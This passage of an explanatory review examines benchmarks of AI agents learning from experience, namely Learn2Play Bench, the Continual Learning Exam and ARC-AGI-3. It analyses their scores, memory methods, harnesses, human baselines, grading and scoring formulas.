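| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 | 5.13 |
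| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 | 6.30 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.0 | 52.2 | 19.8 | 5.37 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | 50.2 | 17.1 | 4.24 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 58.3 | 39.9 | 10.7 | 2.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 41.1 | 14.5 | 3.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.9 | 35.6 | 15.7 | 3.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.2 | 38.2 | 14.7 | 3.66 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 | 1.83 |

Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest Max and Mean, but Qwen 3.8 Max has the highest gain and slope. Qwen's 2.2-point lead in gain is small compared with the standard deviation between trials, which is about 4 points for each model.

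Qwen also had more room to improve than Opus 5.5. In Plague, the player must find and isolate two hidden carriers of a disease. Opus 5.5 scored 100 in the first episode of every trial and averaged 97, so its gain was −1.7. Qwen averaged 26 and gained 28.3. Opus 5.5 also started high in Lost and Found and Model Auditor, where its gains were negative and Qwen's were large. These three games add about four points to the difference between the two models' overall gains, which is more than Qwen's whole lead.

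On the five hard games, where there was usually more left to learn, Opus 5.5 gained 24.7 points on average and Qwen 22.2. Qwen may still be the better learner in some of the other games, but its first place in the table is not good evidence that it learns faster in general. Dividing each gain by the distance between the starting score and 100 would reduce this ceiling effect. A rise from 90 to 95 would then count as much as a rise from 50 to 75.

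An agent can also score higher without having worked out all the rules. Several agents made a perfect escape from the dungeon in at least one trial, but none of those whose logs Li and colleagues checked had mapped it completely. Conversely, an agent may know a rule but fail to plan around it. In Haunted Inn, the player must assign guests to rooms without breaking hidden taboos. Opus 5 had noted that actors must not sleep next to scholars, but it filled the rooms one guest at a time and had no safe room left for the last actor. In the next episode, it kept rooms in reserve.

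### Raw histories and summaries

Li and colleagues also kept the backbone fixed and changed how the agent carried experience from one episode to the next. They compared five memory methods with an agent that remembered nothing between episodes:

- Raw histories put the complete record of earlier episodes in the prompt and drop the oldest only when space runs out.
- Reflexion has the model write short lessons after each episode.
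- ReasoningBank also extracts lessons from successes and failures, in the form of reusable reasoning strategies.
- EvoTest rewrites the agent's instructions, along with a small program that picks out the important facts about the state of the game.
- Agent Workflow Memory saves sequences of steps from successful episodes and ignores failed ones.

| Method | Backbone | Max | Mean | Learning Gain | Learning Slope |
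|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw histories | Kimi K3 | 63.3 | 48.0 | 16.9 | 4.69 |
| Reflexion | Kimi K3 | 61.6 | 40.4 | 14.8 | 3.35 |
| ReasoningBank | Kimi K3 | 59.9 | 40.1 | 8.3 | 2.59 |
| EvoTest | Kimi K3 | 62.4 | 48.0 | 1.8 | 1.01 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | Kimi K3 | 56.1 | 37.0 | 4.8 | 0.62 |
| No memory | Kimi K3 | 54.7 | 31.9 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| Raw histories | Claude Opus 5 | 60.9 | 48.2 | 11.4 | 2.87 |
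| Reflexion | Claude Opus 5 | 64.8 | 48.8 | 11.6 | 2.93 |
| ReasoningBank | Claude Opus 5 | 60.2 | 45.3 | 12.3 | 2.85 |
| EvoTest | Claude Opus 5 | 66.1 | 51.3 | 9.4 | 2.52 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | Claude Opus 5 | 50.7 | 37.8 | 0.7 | 0.43 |
| No memory | Claude Opus 5 | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 | −1.08 |

With Kimi K3, raw histories score highest on all four measures, although EvoTest matches them on Mean to one decimal place. With Opus 5, other methods score highest on every measure, with EvoTest leading on Max and Mean, ReasoningBank on gain and Reflexion on slope. Many of the gaps between methods are no larger than the variation between trials.

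Li and colleagues suggest that a summary can turn a hasty conclusion into a rule, while a raw history keeps the evidence the agent would need to correct it. Their example comes from GemForge, where the player combines ingredients and gems to make more valuable gems. An agent using EvoTest with Opus 5 tried to combine jade and opal and failed. Its rewritten instructions then prohibited combining any gems of that level or the next, including pairs it had not tried. It scored 83 out of a possible 791 in each of the last three episodes.

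The explanation is plausible, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that one case doesn't establish it. The same game, GemForge, provides a counterexample, in which Kimi K3 reached a Max of 82 with EvoTest but only 29 with raw histories. An agent can draw hasty conclusions even without a summarising step. In OpenCode, Opus 5 gave up on combining the most valuable gems after one failure and kept repeating a plan worth 426 points.

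Averaged over Kimi K3, Opus 5 and GPT-5 Mini, raw histories have the best Mean, gain and slope, and Reflexion has the best Max. Raw histories are therefore a strong baseline, but they are expensive because the harness resends the history with every action. With Opus 5, they cost about $3.09 per episode, compared with $0.79 for Reflexion.

Agent Workflow Memory did little better than no memory, perhaps partly because it discards failures. In StreamBench, saving only correct answers worked well, but in a game with hidden rules, a failed attempt may be the only evidence that a rule exists.

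### What a different harness changed

OpenCode did better than all these memory methods with both Kimi K3 and Opus 5. Li and colleagues credit its flexibility, since the model can decide when to look back at earlier feedback, run a calculation or check a plan. The advantage therefore includes better play within episodes as well as better memory between them.

The weakest model, GPT-5 Mini, did not benefit from OpenCode. Its Max was 34.0 with OpenCode and 48.7 in the simpler set-up with no memory. A flexible harness may only help a model that can use it well.

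Li and colleagues then ran two of the backbones in their developers' own harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

| Backbone and harness | Max | Mean | Learning Gain | Learning Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 | 5.13 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 | 6.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenCode | 57.0 | 41.1 | 14.5 | 3.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 74.3 | 54.8 | 22.2 | 5.66 |

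Codex raised GPT-5.6 Sol's Max by 17 points, to the same level as Opus 5's in OpenCode. In Claude Code, Opus 5 had a higher Max than Opus 5.5 and a higher gain than Qwen, the two leaders of the backbone comparison. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra might also do better in their developers' harnesses, but Li and colleagues tested them only in OpenCode.

They attribute the improvement to training, because developers train models in their own harnesses and adapt the harnesses to the models. The experiment doesn't separate this from other differences between the harnesses. Claude Code cost about $0.65 per episode, compared with $2.57 for OpenCode, although it used more tokens. Codex cost slightly more than OpenCode.

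### When the game changes between episodes

An agent that does better each time on the same map may have learned how the game works or just memorised a route. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues gave each re-shuffled game a control version that repeats the same instance every time. The table gives the Learning Slope over ten episodes in each version.

| Agent | Same instance | Changing instances |
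|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 4.30 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 |

Sonnet 5 improved fastest when the instance stayed the same, but its rate of improvement fell by more than half when the instance changed. Opus 5's rate fell much less. In SynergyCorp, the objects on each boss's desk indicate which actions will please that boss. By the tenth episode, Opus 5 had learned what the objects meant, so it could often choose an effective action immediately, while Sonnet 5 tested actions on each new boss. With 30 actions each, Opus 5 scored 137 points and Sonnet 5 scored 67.

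Qwen's slope was slightly higher with changing instances, but its figures cover nine games instead of ten. Li and colleagues give no margins of error for these slopes, so small differences may be due to chance.

Some instances are harder than others, so changing them between episodes can also distort the scores in a single game. In Roommates, where the player groups tenants who get along, Opus 5's score without memory fell by 64 points from the first two episodes to the last two. In Haunted Inn, Kimi K3's score without memory rose by 50 points. Neither agent could have learned or forgotten anything between episodes, so these changes probably reflect the order of the instances and some luck.

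These effects partly cancel out across games. Without memory, Opus 5 had almost the same slope with changing instances (−0.41) as with a repeated one (−0.49), so harder instances are unlikely to explain Sonnet 5's loss. But the gains in the backbone comparison include any such effects, because Li and colleagues did not run OpenCode with its memory erased between episodes. Raw histories with Opus 5 do have a no-memory baseline, and subtracting it gives a gain of 11.4 − (−5.1) = 16.5 points.

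### How people compared

Li and colleagues recruited 21 to 30 college students per game to play the same games. They paid the students to take part and gave bonuses for the highest scores. Unlike ARC-AGI-3, which builds a human baseline into its score, Learn2Play Bench uses human scores only for comparison.

| Player | Max | Mean | Learning Gain | Learning Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 | 7.33 |
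| Five best people in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 | 4.62 |
| All participants | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 | 2.72 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 | 6.59 |

The best people reached higher peak performance than any agent, but Li and colleagues selected them by that measure. The top row takes the best record from each game, so it usually combines results from different people. The agent's figure is an average over all three trials.

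Picking the best of about 25 records can raise a score considerably. Suppose an agent's peaks in a game are roughly normally distributed, with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 20. The best of 25 trials would then average about 99, even though the agent was no better. A fair comparison would apply the same selection to both groups or to neither. The average participant had a lower Max than 30 of the 31 agent set-ups.

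On Mean, the best agent is almost nine points ahead of the best people, even though those people were chosen after the fact. Its lead partly reflects a difference in how they played. The best player in Roommates reached 100 but averaged below zero, presumably because some attempts went very badly. The bonuses for high scores gave students a reason to risk such attempts.

The human lead on Max also comes entirely from the easier games. The best human players and Opus 5 in Claude Code both average about 74.5 on the five hard games. On the other fifteen, the human players average 94 and the agent averages 89.

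Li and colleagues suggest that people reach higher peak scores because they explore more. In the fixed games, they compared the three best people with Opus 5 agents using the six memory set-ups. People varied their actions more from one episode to the next, with an average similarity of 0.54 compared with 0.66 for agents, where 1 means identical actions. After a drop in score, people set a new personal best in the next episode 13 times out of 39 (33%), and agents 52 times out of 238 (22%).

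The similarity figures fit the explanation, but the second comparison is weak. It includes few human cases, and choosing people for their high peaks favours those who set new personal bests. It also leaves out Claude Code and OpenCode, the harnesses in which Opus 5 did best.

People did worse in games that required calculation. In Model Auditor, the player tests an unfamiliar machine and then predicts its outputs. The best student scored 70, while Opus 5 in OpenCode scored 100 in every trial, helped by programs it wrote to find the hidden rule. The students were not allowed to use code.

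Epoch AI avoided the selection problem on EBR-bench, in which people and agents play the board game Earthborne Rangers. Participants had ten playthroughs and knew from the start that the last two would be scored. Anyone who wanted to stop early had to declare that their next two playthroughs would be the scored ones.

Newer models may also have changed the comparison. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of EBR-bench. Li and colleagues did not test any of these three models.

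### One version of each game

Each game can generate many versions from different random seeds, but Li and colleagues scored every agent on one seed per game. The king in Poisoner therefore has the same tastes in all three trials, and a model whose usual first guess suits him benefits every time. The published standard deviations describe variation between trials on these 20 versions and don't show how results would change with others. Running three trials on each of several seeds would be a better test of learning in general.

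The weighting also gives a few games a lot of influence. RedEye, in which a player caught in a time loop on a ship has to rescue the passengers, makes up a tenth of the total. Opus 5.5 gained 69 points on it, which accounts for 6.9 points of its overall gain of 23.0. If all 20 games counted equally, the eleven backbones would rank in the same order on Max, but Qwen's gain would exceed Opus 5.5's by 4.5 points instead of 2.2.

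Three of the five hard games have only estimated reference scores. In DreamGarden, Opus 5 in Claude Code peaked at 85.2 in all three trials, and no other agent or person did better. A score of 85 may therefore be close to the true maximum, which would leave less room for improvement than the scores make it appear.

Another way to combine results across games is to ignore the size of the scores and count only which agent did better. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) does this for ten games. The method estimates each agent's strength from pairwise results, balances the games' influence and reports margins of error. It needs no reference scores, but such a ranking would not show how much an agent improved between episodes.

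Some prior knowledge also remains useful when the rules are invented. In Lost and Found, the player must return items to their owners without revealing details that an impostor could repeat. Opus 5 averaged 90 with no memory between episodes, so it could evidently manage most of the game with common sense and what it learned within a single episode.

The protection against recall may not last either. Li and colleagues published the hidden rules of the scored versions and, for some games, a complete solution, such as the exact mix of plants and animals that gives the best result in Ecosphere. A model trained on that paper could have learned the answers before its first episode. New seeds would change the details, but the model might still have learned, for instance, that the king's tastes stay the same from one banquet to the next and that every menu contains a dish that is almost right.

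## Continual Learning Exam: professional assignments that build on each other

In Learn2Play Bench, an agent plays the same game several times under the same rules. People at work rarely repeat an assignment exactly, but a new one often draws on files and lessons from the previous one. *Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, tests agents on this kind of work with 120 tasks, each made up of five assignments, called levels. An agent has to pass each level to unlock the next.

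More than 50 professionals, including engineers, accountants and financial analysts, based the tasks on their own work. The exam has 600 levels, 92 of them in Chinese, and covers 89 professional roles. An automated reviewer checks each draft, partly by attempting the task, and two people must then accept it. The automated check is meant to keep the exam hard for current agents, so low scores are partly by design.

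### Five levels of work on a processor

In one published ladder, a team has a chip built around Ibex, an open-source processor core. The team uses an old version, and newer versions fix bugs and security faults. The agent has to find out which fixes matter to the team.

1. The team's lead asks what an upgrade to the latest version would involve. The agent lists every changed connection and setting, finds the bug fixes that affect the chip, and emails a workbook.
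2. The firmware lead asks on Slack whether the chip's counter of completed instructions can be trusted. The agent takes its list of fixes from level 1, runs a test program on a simulation of the core and explains every wrong reading.
3. The team decides to keep the old core and patch it. At level 1, the agent should have found that one fix needs a signal the old core lacks, so it has to adapt that fix. It reruns all the level 2 tests before and after patching.
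4. A security architect has to approve the patched core. The agent rechecks the level 1 list for a new prototype, shows which security fixes matter and keeps the level 3 patches working.
5. Customers need a list of known faults in two chips already on sale, one of which has an even older core. The agent reruns tests from levels 2 and 4 on that core, finds out when each bug first appeared and corrects an earlier draft wherever the measurements disagree with it.

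The CLE Team name five kinds of knowledge that should carry over between levels. Data is the clearest example here, since levels 2 and 4 both need the list of fixes. Tools and skills include running the simulation, and domain knowledge includes the official rules for what the counter should count. Strategy could mean testing the core before and after every change. This ladder has no clear example of the fifth kind, user context, which covers preferences the agent learns from the people it works for, such as how a manager likes reports laid out.

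In 88 of the 120 ladders, an assignment or its marking criteria refer to a file from an earlier level. Experience may still help in the other 32, for instance if the agent can reuse a rule it learned earlier, but this is harder to verify.

Within a ladder, an agent carries forward only work that has passed the grader, so it never has to build on an assignment it failed, although people at work often do. In MemoryArena, by contrast, a wrong purchase can spoil later ones.

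### Simulated applications and a model grader

The agent works with 19 simulated applications, such as email, Slack and GitHub, through 1,024 programming interfaces. Each application keeps one database for the whole ladder, so a record the agent changes at level 1 is still changed at level 4. The input files are real and include duplicates and conflicting information.

The 120 ladders run in one fixed order. Files and application records are reset for each ladder, but the harness can keep the agent's memory, including notes and skills, from the first ladder to the last.

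A model grader running on DeepSeek V4 Flash opens the submitted files, inspects the applications and checks them against criteria written by the task authors, 16,125 in total. An agent passes a level only if its work meets every criterion for that level. The average number of criteria rises from about 19 at level 1 to 37 at level 5. An agent that met each criterion 99% of the time, independently, would pass about 83% of typical level 1 assignments and about 69% of typical level 5 assignments.

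The CLE Team compared the grader's verdicts with human labels on 732 criteria from 60 submissions, and the two agreed 96.9% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the human labels at similar rates, 97.3% and 95.5%, so using the inexpensive model as the grader does not seem to hurt accuracy. The grader also gave the same verdict in all three runs on 553 of 556 criteria.

These figures describe single criteria, but one wrong judgement can fail a whole level. The average level has 27 criteria. If the disagreements were spread evenly, the grader would match people on every criterion in only about 42% of levels of that length. Pass-or-fail verdicts should match more often, because a submission that misses several criteria fails even if the grader misjudges one of them. The CLE Team do not publish agreement on whole levels. Their sample also averaged only 12 criteria per submission,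 less than half the exam's average.

### Results for 17 configurations

Each configuration combines one of four harnesses with one of eleven backbones and took the whole exam twice. In Trial 1, the agent could submit once per level. In Trial 2, an agent that failed received diagnostic feedback and could revise its work and resubmit once.

The feedback identifies the category in which the work fell short, but does not include the individual criteria or the reference answers. The criteria for a level are divided into four to six sections on average. If these sections are the categories used in the feedback, it narrows the criteria that the work may have failed to about five at level 1 and six at level 5.

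The table shows results in per cent for nine of the 17 configurations. "Finished" means the agent passed all five levels of a task.

| Harness and backbone | Levels passed, Trial 1 | Levels passed, Trial 2 | Tasks finished, Trial 2 | Cost, Trial 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 42.2 | 47.7 | 23.3 | $721 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0 | 40.2 | 19.2 | $506 |
| Hermes-Agent, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 25.3 | 33.7 | 15.8 | $395 |
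| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.8 | 33.2 | 17.5 | $211 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Terra | 27.8 | 33.2 | 12.5 | $83 |
| Hermes-Agent, Hy3 | 20.3 | 27.3 | 10.0 | $16 |
| Hermes-Agent, Qwen3.8-Max | 25.7 | 26.7 | 2.5 | $135 |
| OpenClaw, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 18.7 | 24.0 | 5.8 | $212 |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.3 | 10.0 | 3.3 | $48 |

Sixteen of the 17 configurations passed more levels in Trial 2, and the median gain was 5.3 percentage points. Sonnet 5 gained the most, 13.2 points, and went from 8 finished tasks to 23. None of the configurations used Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, the two highest-scoring backbones on Learn2Play Bench, so the best agents of late 2026 may do better.

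Six backbone models ran in both Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, two harnesses that work with models from many companies. All six did better in Hermes-Agent, which passed an average of 28.2% of levels in Trial 2, compared with 16.8% for OpenClaw. Most of this gap already existed in Trial 1, when Hermes-Agent led by 9.6 points. The advantage may come from better memory, but it could equally come from better file handling or more persistent work, since Hermes-Agent used almost twice as many tokens as OpenClaw in Trial 2.

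The exam has no human baseline. Experts wrote the tasks, but nobody has measured how often another professional would meet all 27 criteria on the first or second attempt, so it is hard to say whether 47.7% is far below what a competent employee would achieve.

### How one failed level affects the rest

A failed level ends the ladder, and every level after it counts as failed. An agent that can do four of a ladder's five assignments scores 80% if the one it can't do comes last, and zero if that one comes first.

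In Trial 2, Opus 5 passed 286 levels, failed 92 and never reached the other 222. It therefore passed about 76% of the levels it attempted. If an agent had that chance, p, of passing every level it reached, the share of all levels it would pass is

(p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵) / 5

With p = 0.757, this gives 47%, and the predicted share of tasks finished, p⁵, is 25%. Both are close to Opus 5's actual results. The headline scores look low largely because the risk of failure accumulates along each ladder.

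Results depend heavily on where the hard levels fall. Opus 5 stopped at level 2 in 35 ladders, so it never attempted 105 later levels. Qwen3.8-Max in Hermes-Agent passed level 1 in 74% of tasks, well above the median of 62.5%, but finished only three tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra passed the same number of levels, yet Sol finished 21 tasks and Terra 15.

The rule also exaggerates some improvements, because an agent that passes one more level can then attempt others. Between the two trials, Opus 5's success rate on the levels it attempted rose by 3.2 points, from 72.5% to 75.7%, while its overall score rose by 5.5 points.

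In Trial 2, the median pass rate rose within a ladder, from 55% of the tasks that reached level 2 to 80% of those that reached level 5. The CLE Team point out that only the tasks that suited the agent were left by level 5, so the rise may not be a sign of learning. The median configuration had 75 tasks to attempt at level 2 and 14 at level 5.

The exam's software can remove the effect of gating by starting an agent at any level with the earlier files already prepared. If every agent attempted all 600 levels this way, an agent that failed one hard assignment would lose only that level. The main experiments used only full ladders.

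### Feedback, retry and learning

The second trial gives the agent both another attempt and information about what went wrong, so the median gain of 5.3 points can't be credited to either one alone, as the CLE Team acknowledge. The gain doesn't measure learning either, because agents keep their memory in both trials, and an agent that corrects one assignment may do no better on the next.

In terms of the update rule, a retry helps the agent learn only if something from it remains in the persistent state.

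Separating the effects would take at least two more runs, neither of which the CLE Team report.

| Run | Submissions per level | What the agent hears after failing | Memory between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | 1 | That it failed | Kept |
| Bare retry (missing) | 2 | That it failed | Kept |
| Trial 2 | 2 | That it failed, and in which category | Kept |
| Memory reset (missing) | 2 | That it failed, and in which category | Erased |

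The difference between Trial 1 and the bare retry would measure the value of another attempt. The difference between the bare retry and Trial 2 would measure the value of feedback, and the difference between Trial 2 and the memory-reset run would measure the value of what the agent carried from task to task.

Other experiments suggest that retrying without feedback could account for much of the gain. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models submit answers repeatedly and counted a task as solved if any submission was correct. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, repeated submission added 12.7 points without feedback and 16.0 when the models learned whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gains were 9.3 and 25.2. The models could submit up to 999 times, so the sizes of these gains don't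 apply to a single retry, but they show that the value of feedback depends heavily on the task.

The content of the feedback also matters. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five models attempt 30 tasks that required specialist knowledge, with each attempt graded against a list of criteria. They then measured how many of the initially failed criteria were met in the best later attempt.

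| What the model received before trying again | Failed criteria repaired (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its earlier answer | 36.5 |
| Its earlier answers and the verdict that they failed | 34.4 |
| A critique from a model that had not seen the criteria | 36.8 |
| A critique from a model that had seen them | 73.8 |

On these tasks, telling a model only that it had failed helped no more than having it start from scratch. A critique based on the actual criteria doubled the number of repairs. The exam's feedback also comes from the criteria but names only a category, so its benefit could fall anywhere between these two results.

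Category names may be too vague for some failures. In one of Yen and colleagues' tasks, a strength-training coach for women gets a request from someone on a men's netball team. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly refused, but the criteria required it to give the user's gender as the reason. It kept citing the netball team instead and failed five times, even though the feedback had stated the requirement. Feedback saying only that the "explanation" was inadequate would have given it even less information.

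A revision can also break something that was right before. Yen and colleagues found that many revisions failed even though they addressed every point in the feedback, especially when an answer had to meet several criteria at once. The longest checklist in the exam has 112 criteria.

Chance affects the comparison between trials too. At level 1, every agent attempts all 120 assignments in both trials, so it should do at least as well the second time. Yet DeepSeek V4 Pro passed one fewer assignment in Trial 2 in both Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. One run per configuration in each trial is too few to tell whether its memory misled it or the drop was chance, and gains of a point or two could also be chance.

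### Whether agents used their experience

A strong model may pass all five levels without learning anything from the first four. It may already know how to simulate a processor and adapt a patch. The files it made earlier also remain in the workspace, so an agent with no memory of level 1 could open its old workbook and read the list of fixes. That would be sensible professional practice, but it would be little evidence that the agent had improved.

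*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) sets a stricter standard than a higher score on one task. The benefit must also last through delay and interference, remain open to revision when the world changes, and extend beyond the episodes the agent remembers. The exam's ladders let agents show some of this, but passing level 5 doesn't prove that they did.

The CLE Team suggest using a memory-reset control to measure learning across tasks. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, which has 301 task instances in six sequences, already publishes this kind of comparison, reporting each system's gain over the same system without stored experience. GPT-5.4 ranks second on average reward with a gain of 0.189, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code ranks third but has a larger gain of 0.241.

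Researchers could test what an agent learned within a ladder by using the option to start at a later level. Resetting the harness between ladders would not show this. One agent would work through levels 1 to 3 and continue to level 4, while a copy with an empty memory would start at level 4 with the first agent's files. Any consistent difference in their success would come from what the first agent remembered beyond those files.

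Another check could use the existing runs. If feedback in Trial 2 taught agents something lasting, their first submissions on later tasks should pass more often than in Trial 1. The published pass rates count a success on either submission. Separate pass rates for first submissions at level 1, where both trials cover the same 120 assignments, would show whether agents had begun to rely on experience instead of correction. Repeated runs would still be needed to rule out chance.

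### Running costs

Opus 5's second trial used 521 million tokens and took 59 hours of agent time. The 34 runs in the main comparison cost about $4,770 in total. Each level passed in Trial 2 cost about $2.52 for Opus 5, 42 cents for GPT-5.6 Terra and 10 cents for Hy3 in Hermes-Agent. This per-level comparison favors the weaker agents, because their ladders end early and the shorter, early assignments make up a larger share of the levels they pass.

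At these prices, a memory-reset run and a bare retry with Terra would each cost about $83. Repeating each of Terra's four runs three times would cost roughly $1,000, which is less than the cost of two runs of Trial 2 with Opus 5.

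## ARC-AGI-3: discovering a game's rules by playing, scored against people

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of 135 small games. Unlike in the Continual Learning Exam, where the agent is told what each assignment requires, the player has to work out each game's controls, rules and goal by acting and watching what changes. The score depends on how many actions this takes compared with people who are also playing for the first time.

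### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

The score follows a proposal in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), which introduced the first ARC puzzles. Chollet, who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence unless we know where the skill came from. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, and could presumably learn other things too. A chess program, however, may play well because its programmers built in knowledge of the game, or because it practiced far more than any person could. Chollet describes this as "buying" skill with prior knowledge or training data.

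Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise from them. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. He wanted a definition that researchers could turn into a test, and he does not claim that it is the only valid one.

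Such a test has to control for what the test-taker already knows. Chollet proposed tasks that require only Core Knowledge, a set of assumptions people are born with, according to one theory in developmental psychology. Examples are that objects don't suddenly vanish and that some things move in pursuit of goals. He wrote that researchers should not use the test on AI systems with more extensive prior knowledge. Taken literally, this rules out language models, which have learned from much of the web. The foundation tests them anyway, but tries to make their extra knowledge useless by keeping words, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go" out of the games.

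*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a different objection, that a definition tied so closely to one kind of abstract puzzle may lead to a test that measures aptitude for those puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 extends the puzzles to games, but the games are still abstract and played on a small grid. A high score would not prove that an agent could work out how to use the stock-keeping program.

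### What the player sees and does

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. On every turn, the player sees the current grid, sometimes after a short animation, and takes one action. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help.

ARC Prize lists seven possible actions besides restarting. The first four are usually up, down, left and right. The fifth depends on the game and might rotate or pick up an object. The sixth is a click on any cell, and the seventh is undo. The player can see which actions a game allows, but not which cells respond to a click. In official tests, the instructions tell a model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply, but not that the number of actions it takes affects its score.

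In one public game, ls20, the player moves around a map and has to change a symbol until it matches a target, then bring it there. In another, ar25, moving a piece also moves its mirror image, and the second level adds a mirror line that the player can move. The games have four-character codes instead of descriptive names, to avoid giving players hints.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones add mechanics and combine them with what the player has already learned. The 25 public games have 183 levels between them, according to *Schema* (2026), a paper on an agent that plays them. Every game is new, so the benchmark tests whether an agent learns from one level to the next within an episode, not whether it improves from one game to another.

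### How the foundation chose the games

The foundation divides the games into three sets. The 25 public games introduce people to the benchmark. The foundation uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models, with a small risk of leaks because the games pass through other companies' systems. The remaining 55 are fully private and used only in the foundation's prize competition. The private games are harder and mostly rely on different mechanics, so practising on the public ones should help little. The official leaderboard excludes scores on the public set.

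The developers also checked that the games differed from each other. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

An early preview showed that agents might complete levels by chance. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes a contest won by StochasticGoose, an agent that learned which actions changed the screen and then tried those. It completed 18 levels but took about 256,000 actions. For the full benchmark, ARC Prize tested the levels with programs that acted at random. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, these programs were not supposed to complete any level within 50,000 steps, or any level after the tutorial within a million.

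Software also mapped levels as graphs, with points for possible game states and arrows for the actions that lead from one state to another. It used these graphs to estimate a random player's chance of winning, which was not supposed to exceed 1 in 10,000. In the published graph of the first level of ls20, however, the chance is 1 in 355. The designers accept that random play can sometimes win a tutorial level, so they evidently applied the limit only to later levels.

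Finally, ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two had to complete every level on their first attempt. Games that failed this test went back to their developers.

### How the score works

The foundation calls the score Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. For each level l that the agent completes, let h be the human baseline and a the number of actions the agent took. The level score is

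Sₗ = min(1.15, (hₗ/aₗ)²)

The agent scores zero on any level it doesn't complete. Only actions in the game count, so the agent can reason or use tools for any length of time without losing points.

Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. If a game has n levels and the agent completes the first k, its score for the game is the smaller of two numbers:

- the weighted average of its level scores, Σ l·Sₗ / (1 + 2 + … + n)
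- the environment cap, (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

The cap prevents an agent from making up for unfinished levels by playing the early ones very efficiently. The total score is the average over all games.

Suppose a game has five levels, with human baselines of 10, 20 and 30 actions for the first three. An agent completes these in 10, 40 and 60 actions and then fails.

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
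|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1/15 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2/15 | 3.3% |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 3/15 | 5.0% |
| 4 | – | Failed | 0 | 4/15 | 0 |
| 5 | – | Not reached | 0 | 5/15 | 0 |

The agent scores 15%, although it completed three of the five levels. The environment cap is 6/15, or 40%, which is above the agent's score and so doesn't change it. The formula in the technical report uses five levels, but the public games have six to ten. The same play would score less in a longer game, and only about 4% in one with ten levels.

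The foundation compares actions level by level because the longest levels would otherwise dominate the score. In the game vc33, people need about 50 actions for level 6 and fewer than five for level 1.

### The cut-off at five times the human count

A full test of a leading model can cost tens of thousands of dollars. To save money, the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level. An agent that completes the level with its last permitted action scores (1/5)², or 4%, and a slower one would score even less without the cutoff, so the foundation considers the effect on scores negligible.

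That is true for the level itself, but an agent that runs out of actions also cannot play later levels, which count for more. Suppose an agent matches people on levels 1, 2, 3 and 5 of a five-level game but needs six times as many actions on level 4. It would score 74% without the cut-off and 40% with it. Such cases were probably rare when models seldom got past the first level, but they could matter more for stronger models that get stuck once and then recover.

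### Whether the cap is 115% or 132%

The formula above differs slightly from the one in *ARC-AGI-3*, which applies the limit before squaring:

Sₗ = min(1.15, hₗ/aₗ)²

This would allow a level score of 1.15², or about 132%, but the text of the same report gives the maximum as 115%. ARC Prize's scoring rules also cap a level's score at 1.15, and *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a harness for these games, gives the same limit. The printed formula therefore seems to have its square in the wrong place.

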